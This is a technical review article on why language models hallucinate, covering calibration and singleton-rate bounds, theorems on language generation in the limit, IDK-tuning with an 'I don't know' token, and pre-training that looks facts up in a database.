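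Log loss penalises misplaced probability, so a model that cannot tell which of 365 dates is correct does best by giving each the same probability, about 0.27%. The false assertion appears only when someone uses the model and software samples one of those dates. The software prints the date in an ordinary sentence, without any sign of how low its probability was.

### Why log loss keeps miscalibration small

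A model could escape the bound if $\delta$ were large, but log loss pushes $\delta$ towards zero. To see why, multiply the probabilities of all accepted statements by a factor $s$ and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the original average loss, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L} - p(\mathcal{A})\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(\mathcal{A})\bigr).$$

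At $s = 1$ the slope of this function is $\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not reached a local minimum. In the birthday example, the model with half its probability on "I don't know" has a slope of +1/2. Shrinking $s$ lowers the loss until the abstentions are gone and the loss is back at 5.90.

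The argument rests on the modest assumption that a large model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 offer suggestive evidence. They show that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. But the plots cover only a choice among four letters. Kalai and Vempala's theorem uses calibration over generated claims, which they concede is computationally intractable to measure for many models.

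### Facts that appear once

To estimate how often a model will encounter facts missing from its training text, like the birthday in the example, both papers use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20 of the first 100 butterflies in a collection are the only ones of their species, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates how much is missing from it.

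Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$. They consider $N$ training examples, each a question with an answer, where the right answers follow no pattern. If every question has at least $K$ possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum is close to 20% only when the dataset is large. With a million examples, the correction for sample size is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to 7.7%. With 100 million examples, the minimum is 18%.

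The singletons only indicate how many facts are missing from the training text altogether, so the theorem does not imply that models go wrong on the facts they have seen once. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and guesses evenly when it has seen none. This algorithm is perfectly calibrated and its error rate is close to $\mathrm{sr}$, so the lower bound cannot be made much stronger.

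This algorithm can also output "I don't know". For each question, it does so at the same rate as the training distribution, whether or not it has seen the answer. Abstentions in the training text therefore don't teach a well-fitted model to abstain when it hasn't seen the answer. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in their Classical Chinese model, which expressed doubt where the texts did.

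The singleton rate varies with the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about who ate what appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of its claims about meals. Books and articles, by contrast, are mentioned repeatedly in CVs, catalogues and other people's bibliographies, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as a network too small to store everything in its training text.

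Weak models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. A trigram model cannot determine whether "completely out of" should be followed by "his mind" or "her mind", because the pronoun that decides it is too far back. Its error rate on such pairs is at least one half. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. In cases like these, a better model would fit the text more closely and also make fewer errors. The trade-off between fit and truth applies to facts that the model has no way to learn.

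These results are idealised. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text has no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact, and they expect more errors when these assumptions fail. But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that messy real text might instead lower the minimum error rate, for example because a document usually contains several facts.

### What a changed objective gives up

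The bound also implies that a model making few errors on facts it cannot know must have a large $\delta$, so its probabilities must depart from the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models that fit their text well, and they reject the popular view that it is inevitable for all models. Vempala, presenting their work in December 2025, saw no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce the hallucination rate to zero. The GPT-4 plots suggest that post-training already sacrifices some calibration, and a new pre-training objective would sacrifice it earlier.

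The theorems don't estimate how much the loss would rise in practice. Moving a share $a$ of the probability to "I don't know" adds $-\ln(1-a)$ to the loss wherever the text continues with something else. Suppose one token in a thousand states a fact that the model has no way to predict. Moving 90% of the probability at those tokens alone would raise the average loss by 0.0023 and perplexity by about 0.2%. Moving just 10% at every token would raise perplexity by 11%. The increase therefore depends heavily on whether training can restrict the change to the right tokens. Encouragingly, Ahdritz and colleagues found that small models carry an internal signal of when they lack information.

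The bound applies when software samples answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, but software can instead always choose the most probable answer. In the birthday example, if each complete answer counts as one choice, moving 1% of the probability to "I don't know" would then make the model abstain every time, because each date has only 0.27%. This would add 0.01 to the loss, and a model that knew the date would still give it. However, models that don't know an answer rarely spread their probability so evenly, and a model that gave one date a probability of 5% would still guess.

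Small changes in perplexity may not reflect the full effect on capability. Vempala told IBM Think, IBM's online magazine, that developers could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pre-training, but that doing so might have other undesirable consequences. Because nobody fully understands why next-token prediction with log loss works so well for generating entire documents, he considered it unclear whether such a change would reduce overall performance. His uncertainty is more a reason to run experiments than evidence of harm, and Cohen, Dobler and colleagues had already tried a related change with their "I don't know" token.

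### Hallucination against breadth

A model can also avoid errors by restricting itself to a narrow range of safe statements. A separate line of theory studies how much range it must lose. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) model the problem as a game without probabilities. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, which could stand for all true statements. An adversary picks one language from a countable list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one. The generator must respond with new strings and gets no feedback on whether they are right. It succeeds if, after some point, all of its strings belong to the language.

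Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying the language from examples is impossible for most interesting lists.

The algorithm succeeds by restricting its output. Suppose there are two candidate languages, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. As long as only even-length strings have appeared, a generator that produces only even-length strings will be correct under either candidate, but it will miss every odd-length string if the true language is the larger one. With infinitely many candidates, this ambiguity may never be resolved, and the algorithm may restrict itself to increasingly sparse parts of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of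 output.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a better algorithm could avoid both hallucination and mode collapse. In their version, the examples are random samples from the language. A generator is consistent if, as the sample grows, the probability that it can produce anything false or already seen goes to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen string of the language goes to one. They proved that no next-token generator can have both properties for any list of languages that Gold and Angluin's results show to be unidentifiable.

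The proof shows that such a generator could be used to identify the language, which is impossible. If a generator could produce exactly the unseen strings of the language, anyone could test whether a string belongs to the language by checking whether the generator can produce it. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently obtained similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) shows that the tension exists under every formal definition of breadth in the earlier work.

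These definitions are so strict that a generator counts as inconsistent if it could produce a single false string, however improbable. Ordinary language models give every string some probability, so they all fail this test, even those that would hallucinate once in a billion answers. The result therefore gives no hallucination rate to compare with Kalai and colleagues' bound.

Kalavasis and colleagues' positive result is more useful for designing an objective. If the training data also includes strings marked as not belonging to the language, a generator can achieve consistency and breadth for every countable list of languages. They take this as a sign that post-training feedback is important, but the theorem does not restrict negative examples to post-training. Ordinary log loss on true text includes no falsehoods marked as false, whereas an objective that uses labels or a judge's scores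 can provide them during pre-training. The theorem guarantees success only in the limit, so it does not show how many negative examples a real model would need.

Later work, beginning with *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), treats breadth as a matter of degree, and its results look more favourable at first sight. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) recount their earlier result that if the strings of a language have a fixed ranking, for instance by importance, a generator that eventually stops making errors can always cover at least half of them. Even a generator that knew the language from the start could guarantee only about half, because the adversary can reveal the other half first. By this measure, avoiding errors does not reduce the breadth a generator can guarantee.

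This loss also appears in local measures of coverage. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proved that for some lists of languages, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions of the true language almost empty. Kleinberg and Wei then placed strings in a space of two or more dimensions, much as language models represent texts by lists of numbers. In that setting, the best coverage of one possible language may require worse coverage of another, so the generator's designer must decide which to favour.

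These proofs assume an adversary far more hostile than any real corpus, so they don't predict what will happen to a particular language model. They do suggest how a loss of capability could go unnoticed. A model trained to avoid errors might keep its average benchmark scores while losing range in certain topics or styles, and a test of overall fluency or knowledge would probably miss this.

### False premises and mistaken users

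The theorems about guessing explain little of over-compliance beyond factual errors. A model may accept a question about a cat's feathers even though a competent base model can tell that cats have none. Its misjudgement rate on such statements is close to zero, so the lower bound on its errors is too. The same applies when a user disputes an answer that the model knows well. The theorems therefore don't imply that a well-fitted model must give way in these cases, or that log loss is to blame when it does.

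The proof can't be extended to flattery or dangerous instructions by counting them as errors, because it assumes error-free training text. Real text contains plenty of both, and a well-fitted model will reproduce them even if it has no gaps in its knowledge. An "I don't know" option would not remove habits like these. They call for changing the text that the model learns to imitate or how training rewards the model.

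## Adding an "I don't know" token to the loss

Under Kalai and colleagues' bound, a base model can make fewer errors about facts it cannot learn only if it fits its training text less closely. IDK-tuning loosens that fit on purpose. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues gave existing models a new token for "I don't know" and changed the log loss so that every wrong prediction moves part of the target probability onto that token. After about a billion tokens of this training, Mistral-7B gave far fewer wrong answers on five tests of factual knowledge. The number of right answers held steady on one test and fell by about two-fifths on another.

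### Splitting the target

Ordinary log loss puts the whole target on the true token, $x_t$, the one that comes next in the document. IDK-tuning puts a share $\lambda$ on the IDK token instead:

$$L_{\text{IDK}} = -(1-\lambda)\log q(x_t) - \lambda \log q(\text{IDK}), \qquad \lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{q(x_t)}{\max_v q(v)}\right).$$

The constant $\Pi$ caps the share, and Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.5 without tuning it. If the true token is the model's top prediction, the fraction equals 1, so $\lambda$ is zero and the loss is the ordinary log loss.

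Suppose the model gives the true token a probability of 0.1 and its top choice, a wrong token, 0.4. Then $\lambda$ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.4) = 0.375, so the target is 0.625 on the true token and 0.375 on IDK. Each update moves a token's score in proportion to the gap between its target and its current probability. The upward push on the true token is therefore 0.525, compared with 0.9 under the ordinary loss, and IDK receives most of the difference. The downward push on the wrong token is 0.4 under both losses, so the new loss penalizes the wrong guess no more heavily but shifts some of the freed probability from the true token to IDK.

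$\lambda$ depends on how far the true token's probability falls below the favourite's. Cohen and colleagues describe it as larger when the model is more uncertain, which isn't quite accurate. If the wrong favourite had a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.4, the model would be less uncertain, yet $\lambda$ would rise to 0.44. This is arguably a better signal than uncertainty, because confident errors are the hardest to catch by other means. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, taught assistants to say "I'm not sure" wherever the assistants' own token probabilities were low. That signal missed confident errors, which made up 36% of all the test items. In IDK-tuning, the document supplies the right answer during training, so a confident error produces the strongest signal. The model still has to recognise such cases later, without a document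 to supply the answer.

With a cap of 0.5, the IDK token never gets a larger share of the target than the true token at any single position, but it can still become the model's top prediction. In the unknown birthday example, if each of the 365 dates is one token, different documents support different dates, while IDK gets a share of the target in every document. The maximum in the formula covers the whole vocabulary, apparently including the IDK token, so once IDK has overtaken the individual dates, $\lambda$ is close to 0.5 whichever date appears. The loss is then lowest with about half the probability on IDK and the rest spread over the dates, so software that always picks the most probable token would output IDK every time.

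The same feedback can run out of control. When Cohen and colleagues replaced the log loss with the split loss without safeguards, their models learned to put most of their probability on IDK whatever the text. A likely reason is that without a cap, a dominant IDK token pushes $\lambda$ towards 1, which makes the token even more dominant. Besides the cap, they added a penalty of $-\log(1 - q(\text{IDK}))$ that applies only when the model's top prediction is correct. The penalty is close to zero when IDK has a probability of 1%, but rises to 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 90%. With both safeguards, most runs were stable.

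Cohen and colleagues also removed or varied parts of the loss one at a time. Fixing $\lambda$ or leaving out the penalty made Mistral decline more of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Raising the cap caught more of the original model's errors but slightly increased needless abstentions.

### Fewer wrong answers, and sometimes fewer right ones

All the experiments continued pre-training existing models, partly because these already have roughly calibrated probabilities from which to compute $\lambda$. Besides Mistral-7B, Cohen and colleagues trained the Pythia models, a family of the same design in sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. They trained Mistral for 1,024 updates on text from The Pile, a large public collection of English documents. They also trained a second copy of Mistral on the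 same text with the ordinary loss, as a matched baseline that many studies of hallucination lack.

The main tests were closed-book. Three came from LAMA, a collection of facts written as incomplete sentences, and the other two were TriviaQA and PopQA. GPT-4 rewrote the TriviaQA and PopQA questions as incomplete sentences, such as "Michael Jackson was born in".

Precision here is the share of correct answers among the items the model completed with something other than IDK. Recall is the share of correct answers among all test items, so abstaining lowers it only if the model would otherwise have been right. For a model that never abstains, both equal its accuracy. Recall divided by precision gives the share of items the model attempted.

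On TriviaQA, precision rose from 52.0% to 72.5% and recall stayed at 52.0%. The tuned model therefore attempted about 72 of every 100 questions and got 20 wrong, compared with 48 for the original. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1% but recall fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. The tuned model attempted only 26 of every 100 questions, giving almost 59 fewer wrong answers but also 15 fewer right ones. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell on PopQA from 35.5 to 32.5 but rose on the other four tests.

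The table converts the published precision and recall for Mistral into right and wrong answers per 100 questions, and the remainder are questions the system declined. The first column of figures shows the copy trained on the same text with the ordinary loss. The next two show methods of declining that leave the original model unchanged.

| Test | Ordinary loss | Confidence threshold | Semantic entropy | IDK-tuning |
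|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.8 right, 51.2 wrong | 40.0 right, 26.7 wrong | 38.9 right, 16.6 wrong | 40.6 right, 16.5 wrong |
| LAMA T-REx | 69.9 right, 30.1 wrong | 63.5 right, 15.5 wrong | 65.4 right, 8.9 wrong | 65.5 right, 8.5 wrong |
| LAMA SQuAD | 48.0 right, 52.0 wrong | 33.5 right, 18.5 wrong | 44.5 right, 18.9 wrong | 44.3 right, 17.2 wrong |
| TriviaQA | 52.2 right, 47.8 wrong | 41.1 right, 17.3 wrong | 52.5 right, 24.1 wrong | 52.0 right, 19.7 wrong |
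| PopQA | 35.2 right, 64.8 wrong | 20.6 right, 11.3 wrong | 20.4 right, 9.3 wrong | 20.5 right, 5.7 wrong |

The extra text can't explain the improvement. Ordinary continued training changed Mistral's accuracy by at most 2.2 points on any of the five tests, and didn't always raise it. The Pythia models had already been trained on the text used for IDK-tuning, so extra text is hardly a concern for them.

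Cohen and colleagues read 200 of the tuned Mistral's failures, 40 from each test. In 68.5% of them, the model gave the same wrong answer as before the training. In 9%, the original model had been right, so the training also damaged some knowledge. Recall on TriviaQA was therefore probably unchanged because small gains offset small losses. Another 16% were abstentions in ordinary words, such as "unknown" or "mystery". The automatic scoring counted these as errors, so the table slightly overstates how often the tuned model was wrong. These abstentions are surprising because the loss rewards only the special token. Training the model to use the token seems to have also made it decline in ordinary words, though less so in the smallest Pythia model, where such abstentions made up 7.5% of failures.

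BERT's results show that precision alone can be misleading. On the SQuAD part of LAMA, its precision rose from 9.5% to 80.2%, but it attempted only 8 of every 100 items and got 6.4 right. It did much better on T-REx, where it kept 53.0 of its original 59.8 correct answers per 100 items, while a confidence threshold with almost the same precision kept only 35.9.

Results were less favourable on six broader benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Mistral's average precision rose from 28.2% to 48.8%, but its recall fell to 20.8%, a loss of about a quarter of its right answers. The original 28.2% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Some of the lost right answers may have been lucky guesses, so the benchmarks are a poor measure of how much general ability the training removed.

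### Methods that leave the model alone

A developer could get a similar effect without new training. The simplest method is to decline to answer whenever the first token of the answer has a probability below a threshold. Cohen and colleagues tuned this threshold on separate questions to make the comparison demanding. A second method, asking the model whether its answer is true, improved precision much less, reaching 40.3% on PopQA.

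Semantic entropy is the strongest rival. The model answers the same question several times, software groups the answers by meaning, and the spread across groups indicates how unsure the model is. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives the example of a small model that answered one multiple-choice question with D, A, B, D and C. The groups hold 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the answers, so the entropy is

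$$-0.4\log_2 0.4 - 3 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 1.92 \text{ bits},$$

compared with zero if all five had agreed. Cohen and colleagues used a simpler rule that accepts an answer only if its group contains more than half of the samples. It would decline in this example, because the largest group has two of the five.

IDK-tuning clearly outperforms the confidence threshold. On PopQA it gave as many right answers and half as many wrong ones, and on TriviaQA it gave 11 more right answers per 100 but about two more wrong ones. Semantic entropy comes much closer. It is within two points of IDK-tuning on right answers in every test, and within half a point on wrong answers in two parts of LAMA. IDK-tuning is noticeably better only on TriviaQA and PopQA, where it gave about four fewer wrong answers per 100.

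Even that comparison needs care, because a system that declines more often usually looks more precise. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing methods at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions attempted. On TriviaQA, IDK-tuning attempted 72% of questions and semantic entropy 77%, so a stricter rule for semantic entropy might close part of the gap in precision. PopQA is stronger evidence for IDK-tuning, because the two methods gave almost the same number of right answers there. To match IDK-tuning's precision, semantic entropy would have to discard three or four more answers per 100, nearly all of them wrong.

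Zhang and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a model trained by reinforcement learning to abstain, though they did not test IDK-tuning. At equal coverage, across nine combinations of model and dataset, the starting model would have got wrong 84.6% of the questions rejected using semantic entropy and 84.3% of those the trained model declined. If that result carries over to pre-training, changing the loss may do little to improve a developer's ability to tell good answers from bad.

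The IDK token could still save computation compared with semantic entropy, because it comes with a single answer, while semantic entropy needs several complete answers to every question for as long as the model is in use. For a heavily used model, this saving might soon exceed the computation needed to train on a billion extra tokens. The IDK token may also give developers more control than other forms of trained abstention, which are usually criticized because training fixes how often the model declines. The token has a probability like any other, so a developer could choose how high it must be before the system declines. Cohen and colleagues report only one setting, so the trade-off at other settings is unknown.

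Another weakness is that in a short factual completion, the IDK token normally replaces the answer's first word, so the model has to decide whether it knows the answer before writing any of it. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) fine-tuned models to use a similar token in different positions. Putting it after the answer worked better overall than putting it first or replacing the answer with it, perhaps because a half-written answer contains evidence that it is unreliable. A pre-training loss can't copy this directly, since ordinary documents don't mark where an answer ends.

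### Text with no single right answer

The new loss treats every token as having one right answer, but at most points in a document several tokens could reasonably come next. In the "Vänern is ___" example, suppose a model's probabilities match real text exactly, with 0.5 on "a", 0.2 on "the" and 0.1 on "in". Whenever the document continues with "the", the loss counts the model's top prediction, "a", as wrong, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3. When it continues with "in", $\lambda$ is 0.4. The loss therefore moves even a perfect predictor away from the correct probabilities.

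The table gives the probabilities at which the updates balance, which is where such a model would end up. The calculation includes the penalty on needless IDK tokens and treats $\lambda$ as a constant within each update.

| Next token | Share in real text | Share after IDK-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | 50% | 54.0% |
| "the" | 20% | 13.5% |
| "located" | 20% | 13.5% |
| "in" | 10% | 6.0% |
| IDK | 0% | 13.0% |

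The IDK token gets 13% of the probability even though there is no fact to know at this point in the text. The most common wording, "a", gains probability, while the less common ones lose a third or more of theirs. If software then blocked the IDK token and sampled from the remaining tokens, "a" would appear 62% of the time instead of 50%. In this idealised case, the new loss makes the model's wording less varied.

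Cohen and colleagues' fluency test could easily have missed this narrowing. They had Mistral summarise legal contracts, Reddit posts and technical documents about 5G networks, and scored the summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order. Compared with the matched baseline, the scores fell only slightly, from 17.4 to 17.2, from 14.1 to 14.0 and from 37.3 to 36.9. But because the IDK token was likely to turn up somewhere in a longer text, the evaluation ignored it and took the most probable remaining token at each step. In the Vänern example, that token is "a" both before and after training, so the narrowing would not affect the score.

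Ignoring the token also reflects a practical limit on how people could use the model. If IDK had a 1% chance of appearing at each position, a 100-token summary would contain at least one 63% of the time, and readers wouldn't know what to do with most of them. The evidence for the token's benefit therefore comes from running the model with the token in use, while the evidence that fluency is preserved comes from running it with the token ignored. Vempala's worry that rewarding "I don't know" in pre-training might harm the generation of whole documents remains largely untested.

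In *What if AI admitted its weaknesses?*, a Hasso Plattner Institute interview with two of the method's designers, Konstantin Dobler acknowledges that some questions have several correct answers and that creative writing has no defined right or wrong. The designers suggest restricting the loss to tokens such as names. This would remove most of the distortion in a case like "Vänern is ___", but it would probably require outside software to find the names.

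### Why the smallest models failed

On the Pythia models, recall after IDK-tuning rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, while precision rose only slightly. So the larger models abstained about as well as the smaller ones but gave up fewer answers. IDK-tuning failed altogether on the 70-million and 160-million-parameter models.

The probabilities of these two models flattened towards a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, rather than collapsing onto the IDK token. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model predicted no tokens correctly. Both models recovered somewhat by the end of training but remained worse at modelling text than before.

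Rounding probably caused the failure. Cohen and colleagues started the new token with random parameters, and in these two models its initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. Because the loss contains the logarithm of that probability, the first wrong predictions produced enormous penalties and updates that damaged the model. In the 410-million-parameter model, the initial probability was still below 5 in a billion, but it was large enough to prevent the failure.

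That makes the failure look repairable, and Cohen and colleagues suggest starting the token with a higher probability. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) did something similar when fine-tuning a model to output "don't know", in a system that inserts pauses for extra computation. Before training, it added a constant to the token's score, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the desired starting probability to the old one. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, all equally likely at the start, and the desired probability is 10%, the constant is ln 5,000, or about 8.5. Nobody has reported retrying the small Pythia models with this correction, so it is still uncertain whether small models can learn the token at all.

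### Successors

Two of the same researchers worked on the most direct follow-up, *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025), which examined the tuned Mistral's internal activations. For each layer and each of 16 datasets, they fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. They report that IDK-tuning improved these predictions on average, and that the best predictions came from earlier layers than before. This suggests that the training changed the model's internal signal of correctness as well as teaching it to output a new token.

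Their detailed results are less clear. With the best layer chosen for each dataset, the classifiers did better on the tuned model for 7 of the 16 datasets and worse for 9, and their average accuracy fell from 68.9% to 67.3%. Classifier accuracy rose from 74.7% to 82.9% on PopQA but fell from 76.0% to 69.3% on TriviaQA, although IDK-tuning improved precision on both. Both sets of results can be correct, because average accuracy at one layer may rise while accuracy at each dataset's best layer does not. But the results do not establish that the model became generally better at recognizing gaps in its knowledge.

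Cohen, Fahn and de Melo reused the existing model, and the other later work with uncertainty tokens described here adds them in fine-tuning. As of December 2026, no published model appears to have been trained from scratch with an "I don't know" token in its loss, and no one appears to have independently replicated IDK-tuning. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues trained models from scratch in 2026, but they hid names in the text and kept the ordinary loss.

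Using this loss from the start of pre-training would create two problems. A new model soon learns how common each word is and little else. Suppose it gives "the" a probability of 5% in every context, and the document continues with a word to which it gives 0.01%. Then $\lambda$ is 0.499, and almost half of the target goes to IDK. This would happen at most positions, so IDK would at first indicate only that the model is untrained. It would also nearly halve the push towards the true token when the model has most to learn. Raising $\Pi$ gradually from zero might avoid both problems. Starting early could also help, because a model trained with the token from the start might learn to separate what it has memorised from what it hasn't more cleanly than one given the token only after pre-training.

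It is also unclear whether the model would still use the token after being trained into an assistant. Cohen and colleagues present as an advantage that developers could later fine-tune an IDK-tuned model that already expresses uncertainty, but they did not test this. Ordinary instruction data contains no IDK tokens, so instruction tuning would probably teach the model to stop using the token unless the developer kept the special loss or added examples with the token.

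The results for IDK-tuning all concern factual errors or general performance, not over-compliance. Cohen and colleagues ran none of the four tests from *H-Neurons*, and the token suits those tests poorly. A model that outputs IDK when asked about the colour of a cat's feathers avoids inventing a colour, but it doesn't correct the false premise that cats have feathers. If a user disputes a correct answer, switching to "I don't know" abandons that answer just as agreeing with the user would. When a request is harmful, the model may know the answer, and a loss that discourages only wrong predictions doesn't train it to withhold that answer.

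## Keeping facts out of the model's weights

IDK-tuning gives a model a way to decline, but training still pushes the model to memorise every fact in its corpus, even those that appear only once. Two groups have tried to remove that pressure. Zhao and colleagues, at Cornell University, trained models to look facts up in a database, and their largest model more than doubled its score for factual accuracy in biographies. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues hid names behind placeholders, and their models recalled almost nothing but used documents supplied with a question better. Both methods make models rely on outside evidence instead of recalled facts. This reliance reduces factual errors when the evidence is available and correct, but a larger experiment from November 2026 suggests that it can also make models more likely to follow false evidence.

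### Turning facts into lookups

Small models have little room for facts, which is one argument for using a database. *KARLA* (2026), which trains models to query an existing knowledge base, cites estimates that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Zhao and colleagues' largest model has 382 million parameters, so it could store about 764 million bits. Their corpus of roughly 3 billion Wikipedia tokens yielded 54.6 million facts, which leaves about 14 bits per fact. A date within a known century takes about 15 bits. A nationality takes far fewer, but storing all the facts would still leave the model little room for anything else.

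The database stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. To extract these facts, Zhao and colleagues first had GPT-4o add database queries to a small set of passages. GPT-4o was given each passage whole, so some of its queries depended on later words, and a model writing from left to right could not have produced them. To filter these out, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained a second model on the annotated passages and discarded the queries it predicted least accurately. They then trained a third model on the remaining queries and used it to annotate the rest of the corpus.

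In the annotated text, "Napoleon was born on" is followed by a query for his birth date, the returned value, "August 15, 1769", and then the same date again as part of the original sentence. Masking sets the weight $m_t$ to zero on the returned value and on the marker that closes the lookup. Everything else still counts towards the loss, including the query and the second copy of the date. The second copy is easy to predict because the first has just appeared, so the model learns to copy the date, and memorising it would barely reduce the loss further. In the earlier example of an unknown birthday, a successful lookup would reduce the loss on the date from 5.90 to almost zero.

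The trained model starts a lookup by producing a marker and then a query, and software inserts the value from the closest match in the database. If no entry is similar enough, the software can insert the word "unknown", but Zhao and colleagues did not train the model to handle this. The model therefore cannot reliably output "I don't know", unlike Kalai and colleagues' example of a system that never hallucinates.

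### What the database improved

Zhao and colleagues compared each lookup model with a matched baseline trained on the same text without lookups. Their main test, FactScore, splits a generated biography into claims and measures the percentage supported by a trusted source, with a penalty for very short biographies. The 382-million-parameter lookup model scored 31.9, compared with 14.0 for its baseline and 34.0 for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large. The lookup model outscored its baseline without making fewer claims. Its biographies contained about 34 claims each, roughly 11 supported and 23 unsupported, compared with about 5 supported and 27 unsupported for the baseline.

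In one published example, the baseline described Ko Itakura, a Japanese footballer, as a pop album from 2003. The lookup model retrieved his position and date of birth. But when it queried the year he joined a club, the database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model supplied the year "2013" itself.

Zhao and colleagues also raised the probability of the marker that opens a lookup when testing on FactScore, and forced a lookup at the blank in T-REx's incomplete sentences. The share of T-REx answers found within the model's first five words rose from 52.0% to 58.1%, but the share with the correct first token barely changed, from 34.5% to 34.6%.

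When four models wrote their own queries, perplexity on the original text fell by about 2 points on average. The lookups again came at positions chosen in advance, which signalled where a fact would come. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up from Cornell, also reports a pessimistic version of perplexity that penalises the model whenever it gives the lookup marker a low probability. The lookup models still had lower perplexity than the baselines.

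General language understanding seems to have suffered little. Zhao and colleagues' largest model averaged 37.8% on five multiple-choice tests and its baseline 37.7%, but guessing would give 30.7%, so a loss could easily go undetected. Better evidence comes from Feldman and colleagues, whose 360-million-parameter models, trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, scored 55.1% with lookups and 55.0% without. Among models of the same size trained only on Wikipedia, the lookup model scored 40.6% and the baseline 41.8%, a small but measurable loss.

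### What happens when the database is missing or wrong

Both groups also switched the database off. The table gives the results for Zhao and colleagues' largest model and two of Feldman and colleagues' models. In the newer design, software finds a matching piece of text using the model's internal activations at the lookup marker instead of a query the model writes in words.

| Model and training text | Test | Baseline | Database on | Database off |
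|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382M, Wikipedia | FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| | T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360M, Wikipedia | FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| | T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360M, web text | FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| | T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

The drops on T-REx show that training kept many facts out of the weights, though far from all of them. FactScore is a better test of guessing than T-REx, and on it the models still wrote biographies without the database, with more than 80% of their claims unsupported. Keeping facts out of the weights did not teach the models to stop when they lacked those facts. Feldman and colleagues' models still scored higher than their baselines with the database off, perhaps because they made vaguer claims, but the published results don't explain why.

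When the database returns the wrong fact, the model usually repeats it. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 answers to PopQA questions and found 45 errors. In 32 of these the lookup returned no correct answer, in 12 the model failed to make the right lookup, and in one it received the correct fact but did not use it. When asked who wrote *Rage*, one model answered Bob Woodward, who did write a book of that title, but the test's listed answer was Jonathan Kellerman. Across the full set of 1,399 questions, forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

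Some of the problems come from annotation errors. In a check of 790 annotations by Claude Opus 5, 76% were fully correct. The software rarely missed a fact, but it often marked phrases that were not facts or marked too much or too little of the text. These errors may teach the model to look things up in the wrong places.

A developer could also leave pre-training alone and use document retrieval, where software finds relevant passages and places them before the question. Zhao and colleagues found that retrieval scored lower than their database on FactScore (20.1 against 23.9) but much higher on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%). The comparison was uneven because they gave the documents to OpenAI's original GPT-2 rather than to the matched baseline trained on Wikipedia. Feldman and colleagues corrected this by comparing models trained on the same web text. The table shows the percentage of correct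 answers. SimpleQA is a set of deliberately difficult short factual questions.

| Method | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Baseline with documents | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
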